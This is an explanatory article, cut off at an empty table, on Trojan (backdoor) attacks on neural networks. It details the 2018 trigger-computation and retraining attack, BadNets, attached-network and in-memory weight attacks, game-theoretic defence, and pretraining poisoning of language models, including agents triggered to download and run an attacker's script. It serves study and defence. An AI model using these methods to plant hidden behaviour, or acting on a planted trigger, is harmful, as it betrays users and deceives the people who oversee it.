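# Trojaning attacks on neural networks, and defending when the attacker's objective is unknown

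## What is a Trojaning attack, and what does it mean to defend against one as a game?

A Trojaning attack plants hidden behaviour in a neural network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input contains a particular pattern, which the attacker chose and keeps secret. Many researchers call this a backdoor attack, and Liu treats the two names as synonyms in *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University.

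In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) altered a publicly available face-recognition model, which names the people in photographs. The altered model still named people correctly, but when the researchers put a small, half-transparent stamp on a photograph, it identified whoever was in the picture as the actor A.J. Buckley. The stamp is the *trigger*, meaning the pattern, phrase or condition that activates the hidden behaviour. "A.J. Buckley" is the *target*, meaning the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. If such a model controlled a door, anyone who knew about the stamp could get in as Buckley.

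### Weights, training data and poisoning

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each name on a list. Its *weights* are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. To set the weights, a developer collects *training data*, which for a face model means photographs with the right name (the *label*) attached, and runs an algorithm that gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on those examples.

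The altered network is hard to interpret. An analyst who suspects a Trojan in ordinary software can usually learn something by reading the code, but a network, as Liu and colleagues point out, is a set of matrices whose meaning is implicit. The original face model and the altered one differ only in the values of some weights, and those values contain no explicit reference to a stamp.

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, distinguishes two ways for an attacker to corrupt a model during training or supply. In *data poisoning*, the attacker inserts or changes examples in the data the victim trains on. To plant a trigger, the attacker adds it to a small share of the training pictures and changes their labels to the target. Training then adjusts the weights until the trigger leads to the target, as it would for any other pattern in the data. In *model poisoning*, the attacker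 changes the weights directly. The 2018 face attack was model poisoning, since the attackers had the finished model and none of its training data.

In the dirty-label attack just described, a person who looks at a poisoned picture may notice that its label is wrong. Attackers can avoid this with a clean-label attack, which *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines as one where the poisoned examples keep their original labels. NIST notes that this usually takes more poisoned examples.

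Many poisoning attacks use no trigger and simply aim to make a model perform badly. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers added spam emails full of words from legitimate mail to the training data, so the filter began to block legitimate mail too. NIST classes this as an attack on *availability*, because the filter becomes useless to everybody. An attack on *integrity*, such as the one with the stamp, misdirects the model on inputs the attacker cares about and leaves its behavior on other inputs unchanged. Developers can usually detect a general loss of quality from the performance figures they already monitor, but a Trojaned model can pass those checks.

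An integrity attack does not need a trigger either. An attacker can poison the training data so that the model mislabels one particular photograph, without altering the photograph itself. A Trojaning attacker has to plant the behaviour and then, after deployment, present an input with the trigger on it, such as a stamped picture. The attacker gains nothing until that second step.

### Measuring an attack

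Two numbers describe how well a Trojaning attack works. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's target. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input with correct label $y$, $T(x)$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = P[f(x)=y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = P[f(T(x))=t \mid y \neq t].$$

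The definitions in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) include the condition $y \neq t$, which excludes inputs that already belong to the target. A stamped picture of Buckley that the model classifies as Buckley is not evidence of an attack. In the face-recognition case, the attack lowered the model's clean accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The model classified 95.5% of stamped pictures from its original dataset, and all of those from a different dataset, as the target.

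Even a model that nobody has attacked can have a success rate above zero, because its ordinary mistakes sometimes land on the target class. In the experiments of *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), models trained on clean labels classified 0.1% of triggered truck pictures as "deer" and 6.1% of triggered dog pictures as "cat". If a defence lowers the success rate to 6%, it has therefore removed the attack's effect on the dog pictures, but some of the effect on the truck pictures remains.

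Anyone with labelled, trigger-free examples can estimate clean accuracy. But computing the attack success rate requires $T$ and $t$, and outside a laboratory only the attacker has them.

### Who defends, and with what

The defender may be the party that trains the model. A trainer has the training data and controls the procedure, so they can screen the examples beforehand or make the training algorithm less sensitive to a few odd ones. The data may still be untrustworthy, since trainers often take it from public collections that strangers contributed to.

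Or the defender may be someone who buys or downloads a finished model. This is common because training from scratch takes time, data and equipment that many users lack. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues cited a speech-recognition model with more than 16,000 downloads in two months, and remarked that users had no way to validate such a model. A buyer with the model's file can examine the weights and retrain them, while one who reaches the model through a vendor's website can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Researchers call full access *white-box* and access to only inputs and outputs *black-box*, with many levels of access in between.

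Testing gives the buyer only limited assurance. *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper on detecting backdoors, uses face recognition as an example. A buyer can confirm that a model correctly names the people in a set of test images, but this guarantees nothing about other images. Even after testing ten thousand photographs without the stamp, the buyer doesn't know how the model responds to it.

Most published defences nevertheless start from the buyer's position. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work on the model after training. Another 33% intervene during training, and very few clean the data beforehand. They consider this emphasis a mistake, because a defender who waits until training is over has already let the attack succeed. They also note the standard assumption that the defender has some clean examples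 that were not used in training.

### Moves and payoffs

Suppose a trainer throws out every training example that lies too far from the typical example of its class. An attacker who knows this will place the poisoned examples closer in and accept a weaker effect. The trainer can respond with a stricter filter, but that also throws out more genuine examples. Ou (2020), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, treats poisoning and defence as a game because each side adapts to the other in this way. Most earlier evaluations held the attacker's strategy fixed, which Ou argues made their results too optimistic. Abad and colleagues found that researchers still almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows about it.

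In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a *payoff* to each player for every combination of moves. For example, suppose one guard has to protect two warehouses. The north warehouse holds goods worth 3 and the south one holds goods worth 1. A burglar visits one of them each night, and gets nothing if the guard is there. Each cell gives the guard's payoff first and the burglar's second.

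| | Burglar goes north | Burglar goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard stands north** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Guard stands south** | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |

The burglar gains exactly what the guard loses in every cell, so this is a *zero-sum game*. A *general-sum game* doesn't have this restriction, so both players can gain or lose together.

If the guard always stands north, the burglar goes south. If the guard then moves south, the burglar goes north, and no fixed pair of moves settles the matter. The guard's way out is a *mixed strategy*, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Let the guard stand north with probability $p$. A burglar who goes north takes $3(1-p)$ on average, and one who goes south takes $p$. The guard's worst case is the larger of these two amounts, and it is smallest when they are equal:

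$$3(1-p) = p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

The guard then loses 3/4 a night on average, wherever the burglar goes. This is the guard's *worst-case strategy* (also called maximin), which makes the largest expected loss as small as possible.

If the burglar goes north on a quarter of the nights, the guard loses 3/4 on average at either post, so no change of plan helps the guard. The burglar cannot do better either. Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* when, as here, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

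So far both players choose without seeing the other's choice. In a *commitment game*, or Stackelberg game, one player fixes a strategy first and the other responds to it. The guard might publish the odds (though not the post for any given night). In the warehouse game, publishing $p = 3/4$ does not hurt the guard, because the burglar cannot exploit it. In two-player zero-sum games, the strategy with the best worst-case outcome, the equilibrium strategy and the best strategy to commit to are the same, a result that *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) traces to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) notes that committing to a mixed strategy in these games neither helps nor hurts.

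This is convenient for a defender, because the guard found the right odds from the guard's own losses, without knowing what the burglar wanted.

Suppose now that the burglar has a client who will pay for some papers in the south warehouse, while the goods in the north are hard to sell. South is now worth 3 to the burglar and north is worth 1. The guard's losses haven't changed, so the worst-case strategy is still $p = 3/4$, which keeps the average loss to 3/4. But a guard who knows about the papers can do much better by publicly committing to stand north on slightly more than a quarter of the nights. South is then slightly more attractive to the burglar, who goes there and finds the guard waiting on most nights. The average loss falls to about 1/4.

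If the two choose simultaneously, the guard stands north on exactly a quarter of the nights in equilibrium and loses 3/4, so the guard benefits from being able to commit in this game. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois state more generally that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. In other general-sum games, playing safe can even do much worse than the equilibrium, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* contains an example.

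When a game isn't zero-sum, its Nash equilibria can also have different payoffs. Ou states that all the Nash equilibria of a game have the same payoff, which is true of two-player zero-sum games but false in general. For example, suppose two friends want to meet and both prefer one café to another. It is an equilibrium for both to go to the café they prefer, but it is also an equilibrium for both to go to the other one.

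The guard's average loss fell from 3/4 to 1/4 only because the guard knew about the papers. If there is no client and the burglar is after the valuable goods, as in the original table, a guard who stands north on only a quarter of the nights loses about 2.25 on average, three times the loss from playing safe.

A defender against a Trojaning attack can usually estimate their own losses. The attacker's payoffs are harder to estimate because they depend on what the attacker wants with the target and on where and how often they plan to use the trigger, which attackers don't disclose. Ou assumes that both players' objectives are public. Ou notes that a Trojaning attack may force the defender to approximate the attacker's objective, so that the game may no longer be zero-sum, but does not analyse that case.

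## How does the 2018 Trojaning attack work?

The name "Trojaning attack" comes from Liu and colleagues, who used it in a 2017 Purdue University technical report and presented the work at NDSS, a computer-security conference, in February 2018. Others had already compared tampered networks to the Trojan horse. In *Neural network Trojan* (2013), Arturo Geigel interfered with a network's training so that it would output hidden commands for a computer to run. In *Neural Trojans* (2017), Liu, Xie and Srivastava considered a vendor who hides malicious functions in a network before selling it. The Purdue researchers asked what an attacker could do with a model that somebody else had trained and published.

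### Starting from a published model

Liu and colleagues imagine a company that publishes a network for driving cars. An attacker downloads it, alters it so that the car makes a U-turn whenever a certain sign appears by the road, and publishes the altered copy. As in the face attack, the attacker has full access to the model but none to its training data. This is realistic because developers often share a model but withhold its data for privacy or copyright reasons. A defence that screens training data would therefore miss the attack.

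The attacker's main difficulty is the lack of training data. In data poisoning, the ordinary pictures in the training set keep the model accurate, while the pictures stamped with the trigger train the model to respond to it. An attacker who starts after the model has been trained has no ordinary pictures of the people it can recognise.

The researchers first tried retraining the face-recognition model on public photographs of people outside its training data, with the trigger added. They used incremental learning, which adds new abilities to a model while changing its weights only slightly. The resulting model classified 99% of photographs with the trigger from the public dataset as the target, but only 36% of those from the original dataset. Its accuracy on photographs without the trigger fell by 4.5 percentage points, to 73.5%.

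The model was already confident about the identities of people in its training data, and small changes to the weights were not enough to override that. It was not confident about strangers. Before the attack, it matched photographs of two celebrities from outside its training data to Jenn Brown and Jim Beaver, with confidence of only 0.33 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the person wearing the stamp is a stranger to the model, as a burglar probably would be, this simple attack already works. Liu and colleagues wanted an attack that also works on people in the training data.

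### Computing the trigger

A neural network computes in a series of layers, each made up of *neurons*. A neuron computes a single number, roughly by multiplying each value from the previous layer by a weight and adding up the results. The last layer has one neuron for each possible answer. The face model has 38 layers and 2,622 possible answers, one per person, and its answer is the person whose output neuron has the highest value.

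The attacker first computes a trigger that produces a very high value in one neuron in the middle of the network, then reconstructs substitute training pictures from the model. Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers so that a high value in that neuron makes the model produce the attacker's target output.

To compute the trigger, the attacker first decides on its position and shape. A *mask* $M$ records this decision. It has the same dimensions as the input, with 1 for each pixel that belongs to the trigger and 0 for the rest. Write $f_n(x)$ for the value of the chosen neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $v$ for the value the attacker would like it to have. The cost

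$$C(x) = (v - f_n(x))^2$$

is large when the neuron is far from that value. (An attacker who uses several neurons adds up one such term for each.) The attacker fills the trigger area with random values, sets everything else to zero, and repeatedly applies

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \left( \frac{\partial C}{\partial x} \circ M \right).$$

The derivative shows how the cost would change if each pixel changed slightly, so subtracting a small multiple $\eta$ of it lowers the cost. The symbol $\circ$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, which cancels every change outside the mask. This technique is called gradient descent. Developers also use it to train networks, but at this stage the attacker adjusts the picture instead of the weights.

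In the paper's example, the mask had the outline of the Apple logo. With a plain logo, the chosen neuron had a value of 0.1. The researchers set $v$ to 100 and ran the search for the maximum number of steps. This turned the logo into a patch of coloured pixels and raised the neuron's value to 10, which was large enough for the attack.

Some neurons hardly respond to anything inside the mask, however long the search runs. Liu and colleagues found that these neurons have weak connections to the neighbouring layers. They therefore choose the neuron with the strongest total connection to the layer before,

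$$n = \arg\max_t \sum_j |W_{jt}|,$$

where $W_{jt}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in that layer to neuron $t$. In one comparison this rule selected neuron 81, and the computed trigger raised its value from 0 to 107. A neuron that the researchers picked at random stayed at 0. When they completed the attack with each, the success rate on the original dataset was 91.6% with neuron 81 and 47.4% with the random one, and clean accuracy was 71.7% against 57.3%. On photographs of strangers, both versions succeeded almost every time.

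An attacker might prefer to choose the trigger, such as a company logo that would not look odd in a photograph. Liu and colleagues also tested this, assuming that the attacker had some of the training data. They stamped an arbitrary trigger on those pictures, looked for neurons whose values it changed, and increased the weights from those neurons to the output. Clean accuracy was 65% and the attack's success rate was 64%. An arbitrary trigger tends to change many neurons slightly and none strongly, so the attacker has to increase many weights, which disturbs the model's ordinary behaviour. An attacker who controls training does not have this problem, and the poisoning attack that *Neural Cleanse* uses as an illustration needs only a white square in the corner of the picture.

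A trigger computed to excite the output neuron for Buckley directly had a success rate of 18.7% on the original dataset and 39.7% on strangers, compared with 100% on both for an inner neuron. Liu and colleagues point out that no layers follow the last one, so the attacker has nothing left to retrain. This is probably a better explanation than the small patch of pixels having too little influence on the output, because in this experiment the search raised the output neuron to 0.987, close to its maximum of 1.

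### Reconstructing the training pictures

The attacker then retrains the model to connect the chosen neuron to the target. Retraining on stamped pictures alone would reduce the model's accuracy on everyone else, so the attacker also needs an unstamped picture for each of the 2,622 names.

The attacker makes these pictures from the model. For each name, the starting point is an average of many faces from an unrelated public dataset. The model's confidence that this average face belongs to, say, Abigail Breslin is low, perhaps 0.1. The attacker then uses gradient descent to adjust all the pixels so as to reduce

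$$(1 - f_B(x))^2,$$

where $f_B(x)$ is the model's confidence in that name, until it is close to 1. The finished picture usually looks nothing like the person. It does produce the same answer as a real photograph would, and Liu and colleagues report that training on such pictures and training on the original ones gave comparable accuracy.

Pictures made in this way are full of abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and a model can come to rely on these as if they were features of a face. After each step, the attacker therefore replaces the picture $x$ with a smoother picture $y$ that minimises

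$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_n (x_n - y_n)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(y_{i+1,j} - y_{i,j})^2 + (y_{i,j+1} - y_{i,j})^2}.$$

The sum on the left keeps $y$ close to $x$, the one on the right penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the face experiment, clean accuracy was 71.4% with smoothing and 69.7% without it, a gain of 1.7 points. (The paper's text reports a gain of 2.7 points, which does not match its results table.) Smoothing hardly changed the attack success rate.

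The researchers also looked for a way to avoid reconstruction when an attacker has a small part of the real training data. They planted the trigger using increasingly large subsets of this data, fitted a curve to the changes in the weights, and extrapolated to the full dataset. The best of the three curves they tried gave a clean accuracy of 64% and a success rate of 68%, while another gave 1% on both.

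### Retraining the later layers

The attacker adds each reconstructed picture to the new training set twice, once without the trigger under its own name and once with the trigger under the label "A.J. Buckley". The attacker then retrains only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output, which takes much less computation than retraining the whole network.

This retraining strengthens the path from the chosen neuron to the output for Buckley. In the paper's illustration, the weight between them rises from 0.5 to 1. That change alone would also make the network more likely to identify some ordinary faces as Buckley, because the neuron is rarely exactly zero on an unstamped picture. Training on the unstamped half of the set corrects for this by reducing the other weights that lead to Buckley.

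The attack worked best with neurons from the middle layers. A neuron near the input depends on only a small part of the picture, so most of the trigger has no effect on it, while choosing a layer near the output leaves few layers to retrain. Using a single neuron also helped. In the face model, the success rate was 86.8% with one neuron, 81.3% with two and 53.4% with all the neurons in the layer.

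### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues attacked four classifiers and a driving model. In the table, "original data" means the dataset that came with each model, and "external data" means similar material they collected from the internet.

| Model | Size | Trigger | Clean accuracy after the attack | Success rate, original data | Success rate, external data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 38 layers, 15.2 million neurons | Stamp on 7% of the picture | 75.4% (down 2.6 points) | 95.5% | 100% |
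| Speech recognition | 19 layers, 5.0 million neurons | Noise over 10% of the recording | 96% (down 3 points) | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 19 layers, 1.0 million neurons | Stamp on 7% of the picture | 55.6% (down 0.2 points) | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence attitude | 3 layers, 19,502 neurons | 5 words out of 64 | 75.5% (down 3.5 points) | 90.8% | 88.6% |

The speech model recognises spoken digits, and its trigger is a short hiss at the start of the recording. In one demonstration, a recording of "seven" with the hiss added was recognised as "zero". The age model classified a 60-year-old woman as a child of about two when the trigger was stamped on her photograph. The sentence model classifies sentences as positive or negative, and inserting the words "trope everyday mythology sparkles ruthless", starting at the 25th word, makes it classify the sentence as positive.

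The driving model has 7 layers and 67,297 neurons, and steers a car in a simulator. It outputs a steering angle between −1 and 1, so the attacker's target is a movement rather than a label. The researchers used a roadside billboard as the trigger and retrained the model to turn slightly right when the billboard was in view. The steering error stayed at 0.018 on the original data but rose to 0.393 with the billboard in view, and the car ran off the track.

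Liu and colleagues report that the trojaned classifiers had an average of 2.35% additional test error. The attack succeeded on an average of 96.58% of stamped original data and 97.15% of stamped external data. These averages exclude the driving model.

The attack on the sentence model is weaker than its reported success rate suggests, because Liu and colleagues counted stamped inputs that already belonged to the target class. This makes almost no difference for the face model, which has 2,622 possible names, but the sentence model has only two possible answers. If half of the test sentences were already positive, and the model classified all of those correctly, a success rate of 90.8% means that the trigger changed the answer for about 82% of the negative ones. With a one-word trigger, the reported rate was 75.3%, which on the same assumption means that the trigger changed the answer for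 only about half of them.

The small loss of clean accuracy in the age model is also misleading. The model sorts faces into eight age bands, and its accuracy at choosing the exact band fell by only 0.2 points. Researchers who work on age recognition often count an adjacent band as correct too, and Liu and colleagues reported in 2017 that accuracy by this measure fell by 8.5 points. The altered model made about as many mistakes as before, but more of them were large, which a buyer who checked only exact-band accuracy would have missed.

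The researchers ran the attack on a laptop without a graphics processor. For the face model, computing the trigger took 12.7 minutes and retraining took 218 minutes. Reconstructing the training pictures took 5,000 minutes because the attacker has to repeat it for every name. These times add up to more than three and a half days, although Liu and colleagues wrote in the paper that the attack takes less than a day. Their conference slides give "several days". The speech and age models took about seven hours each, and the other two less than two hours. Training such models from scratch usually takes weeks to months.

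### A smaller or fainter trigger

A small, faint stamp is harder to notice but makes the attack less reliable. In the face model, a stamp that covered 10% of the picture succeeded every time and left clean accuracy at its original 78%. A stamp that covered 4% succeeded 71.5% of the time and lowered clean accuracy to 55.2%, which made the tampering easier to detect in ordinary tests.

Making the stamp more transparent also weakens the attack. The success rate on original data was 98.8% with an opaque stamp, 86.8% at 30% transparency, 59.2% at 50% and 36.2% at 70%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 72% at every setting, and even the faintest stamp worked on 91% of strangers. The paper lists the stamp behind the headline figure of 95.5% as 70% transparent, which is hard to reconcile with the 36.2%. It was probably 30% transparent, because the 95.5% comes from a comparison of stamp shapes in which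 the square stamp had the same success rate as the 30% setting.

The trigger's shape also affects how often the attack succeeds. A watermark spread across the whole picture succeeded only 59.1% of the time. Some layers of the face model pass on only the highest value in each region of the picture, and a thinly spread trigger supplies that value less often.

### What happens after the download

Users often choose a model by its score on a public dataset. An attacker can exploit this by including that dataset in the retraining. When this was done, the altered face model scored 1.6 points higher than the original, and the altered age model 7.9 points higher. Neither was necessarily better on new faces, because both had adapted to the test data, but Liu and colleagues point out that a user who compares only the scores may prefer the Trojaned model. The trigger also became less reliable, with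 its success rate on the original data falling to 67.2% for the face model and 84.9% for the age model. The researchers did not upload their altered models to the sharing site where they had found two of the originals.

Other users retrain the last few layers of a downloaded model for a new task. The researchers did this with the Trojaned age model, retraining it to recognise gender. It classified 76.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, about the same as a model retrained from the clean original. On photographs stamped with the trigger, its accuracy was only 56.0%, compared with 74.8% for the clean version. The attacker's target is not among the retrained model's possible answers, so the trigger only makes the model unreliable.

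A user might also try to blur the trigger out of each picture before the model processes it. Researchers had proposed such methods, called feature squeezing, against a different attack, which fools an unaltered model by making tiny changes to its input. Reducing the number of colours did not help. With the strongest reduction, clean accuracy fell from 71.75% to 30.4%, while the attack success rate rose from 83.65% to 96.65%.

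Smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it, was more effective. Liu and colleagues anticipated this defense and retrained the model on blurred pictures with wrong labels, so that smoothing the inputs would also reduce clean accuracy. They conclude that clean accuracy and the attack's success rate then fall by similar amounts, but their results don't support this. With a window of six by six pixels, clean accuracy fell from 68.95% to 64.2%, while the success rate on original data fell from 86.2% to 57.9%. A user could reasonably accept that loss of accuracy. But smoothing would do little against stamped pictures of people outside the original data, because the success rate on external data was still 100%.

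### The defence that the researchers suggest

Liu and colleagues suggest a simple way to check a model for a Trojan. A Trojaned model should be somewhat more likely than a clean one to answer with the target, so a user can collect the model's mistakes and count how often each wrong answer occurs. The original face model's mistakes were spread almost evenly over the names, but in the Trojaned model the target stood out. The other Trojaned models showed similar patterns.

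It is unclear how much this proves, because the researchers do not specify whether the mistakes came from ordinary pictures, stamped pictures or both. Stamped pictures would naturally be misclassified mostly as the target, but a user without the trigger cannot make them. On ordinary pictures, the check works only if the attacker has left some bias towards the target, which the unstamped half of the retraining set is meant to remove.

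*Neural Cleanse* reports that the check consistently missed the backdoor in a Trojaned traffic-sign model, and explains that planting a trigger can affect a model's ordinary answers unpredictably, in ways that may differ between networks. The check also assumes the attacker wants one particular label, so it has no obvious equivalent for the driving model, where the attacker wanted a slight turn to the right. In his later dissertation, Liu instead looked for Trojans by stimulating individual neurons inside a suspect model and observing how the outputs changed.

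## Which other attacks belong to the family, and what can their authors want?

The 2018 attack retrained some layers of a finished model. Other researchers have planted triggers at other stages, from the collection of training data to when the model is running on a user's computer. An attacker's access limits what they can plant, but attackers with the same access can have quite different goals.

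### Ways into the model

In 2017 many users paid a cloud company to train their networks. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who sends an outside trainer the design of a network, gets back the weights, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on the user's own test pictures. A dishonest trainer could pass this test by adding a second network that looks for the trigger and a final layer that chooses between the two networks' answers, but the user specified the design and would notice the extra parts. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether training could fit both jobs into the weights of the one network.

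They poisoned the training data. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the trigger was a bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits did not get the attacker's label.

The researchers then attacked a network that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the three resulting networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the sign in the photograph was also classified as a speed-limit sign.

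Gu and colleagues point out that average accuracy on ordinary signs hardly changed, at 90.0% for the honest network and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the others. But the network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the honest one. A user who checked each class separately could well have noticed the drop.

In *Neural Trojans*, where the attacker is a vendor who sells a finished network, Liu and colleagues at the University of Maryland used a trigger that isn't a mark on an ordinary picture. Their network reads handwritten digits, and the trigger is any picture of a 4 printed in a computer font. They compare this to an entry system that a vendor has secretly trained to recognise a spy's face as that of someone with legitimate access. They trained ten networks, one for each target digit, on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed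 4s. The printed 4s produced the target 99.2% of the time on average. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.77%, against 97.97% for a network without a Trojan. (One of the ten targets was "4", which is the right answer for a printed 4, but leaving that network out would lower the average by at most 0.1 points.)

Both of these attacks use poisoned examples, but the attacker also runs the training. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an outsider who can only contribute data has to keep the poisoned share low to avoid alerting the model's builder, and most published experiments assume 5% or less. A malicious builder can poison as much of the data as they like. Gu and colleagues found that their digit attack still worked when triggered pictures made up only 10% of the training set, but even that is more than most experiments assume an outsider could contribute.

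If nobody checks the network's design, the two-network arrangement becomes possible after all. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, left the weights of the original network alone and attached a tiny second network of 32 neurons. They describe the combined model as

$$y = g(x)\,h(x) + f(x)\,(1-h(x)),$$

where $f$ is the original network, $h(x)$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and $g(x)$ is the attacker's answer. So $h$ acts as a switch between the two answers. Tang and colleagues argue that a network trained on poisoned data learns both $g$ and $h$ implicitly, mixed in with everything else.

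The added network takes a fixed four-by-four square of pixels as input. Each trigger makes 5 of the 16 pixels dark and the other 11 bright, which allows 4,368 triggers. A final layer combines the outputs of the two networks, with a weight of 0.7 for the added network and 0.3 for the original. When a trigger is present, the added network gives the attacker's label a score of 1, which contributes 0.7 to that label's total. The original network can contribute at most 0.3 to any other label, so the combined model outputs the attacker's label. On other inputs the added network outputs zeros, so the original network's answer is unchanged.

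Attaching a small network let Tang and colleagues give every label its own trigger, including all 1,000 labels of a classifier for general photographs. The attack succeeded every time on all four of their image datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points. By contrast, when they repeated the *BadNets* poisoning method on German traffic signs, its success rate fell from 97.4% with one target to 52.3% with eight. Attaching the network also takes seconds instead of hours or days. However, a user who compares the file with the published design can find the extra branch, so the attack lacks the concealment that Gu and colleagues wanted.

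An attacker can even trojan a model that is already in use. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) assumes an intruder who has broken into the computer running the model and can overwrite weights in its memory. Sending a complete set of new weights could set off an intrusion alarm, so the intruder wants to change as few as possible. The researchers made a poisoned dataset, calculated how strongly each weight affected the error on it, and retrained only the weights with the largest effect.

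Changing 1,000 of the 45.9 million weights in a picture classifier made it classify 92.8% of triggered pictures as dogs. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 95.0% to 92.2%. Costales and colleagues also attacked a program that checks PDF files for malicious content, using a combination of file properties as the trigger. The reported 97% success rate, like that of the 2018 sentence model, counts inputs that already belonged to the target class. These made up half of the test files, so at least 94% of the malicious files must have passed as harmless.

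### Poisoning a language model

These attacks, published between 2017 and 2020, targeted networks that choose a label from a short list or output a single number, such as a steering angle. Attackers can now target language models, which write text and increasingly operate computers.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. In *post-training*, they train it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone can publish on the web, so an outsider can try to poison the pretraining data.

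Earlier researchers assumed that such an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under this assumption, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether success depends on the percentage or the number of poisoned documents.

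They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). A common rule recommends about 20 training *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Under this rule, the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each began like an ordinary document, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended with several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and runs with different amounts of clean text.

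The researchers measured the effect by comparing the *perplexity* of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and they counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised it by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

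Two other planted behaviours followed the same pattern. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues poisoned the data used for *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model, so that the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. Phrases similar to the trigger rarely set off either behaviour.

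The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, but it may be unusually easy to plant. They did not test whether it survives post-training, but they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

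Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more complicated behaviour and followed it through post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data to be an *agent*, which operates a computer by issuing commands. The attacker wanted the agent to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it on the user's machine.

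One trigger was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", the name of an AI company. Such paths could occur naturally on that company's computers, so this attacker, unusually, would not need to supply the trigger.

The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, and others stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair. The prose documents usually worked better, and they would be harder to filter out because they have no fixed format.

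Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. With prose documents, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.7% for the file paths and 10.5% for the punctuation marks. On the smallest model, the rates were 13.1% and 2.1%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

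So poison in pretraining data can survive clean post-training and lead to an action on someone's computer. It is less clear how little poisoned data an attacker would need. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens here, more than 200 times what Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. Hu and colleagues report that the largest model's success rate was still above zero at a share of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, but that rate may be very small. They also suggest, extrapolating from three small models, that the danger will grow with model size.

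### What the trigger is for

Besides availability and integrity, NIST recognises violating privacy as a third kind of objective. It places backdoor poisoning under integrity, but that label leaves out most of what the attacker wants, since it covers both impersonating A.J. Buckley to open a door and making a car drive through a stop sign.

Gu and colleagues' formal definition includes a function $\ell$ that gives the attacker's chosen label for each triggered input. The attack succeeds on input $x$ if $f(T(x)) = \ell(x)$. Several common objectives differ only in this function. In the table, $y$ is the correct label.

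| Objective | $\ell(x)$ | Example | Triggered inputs that gave the desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
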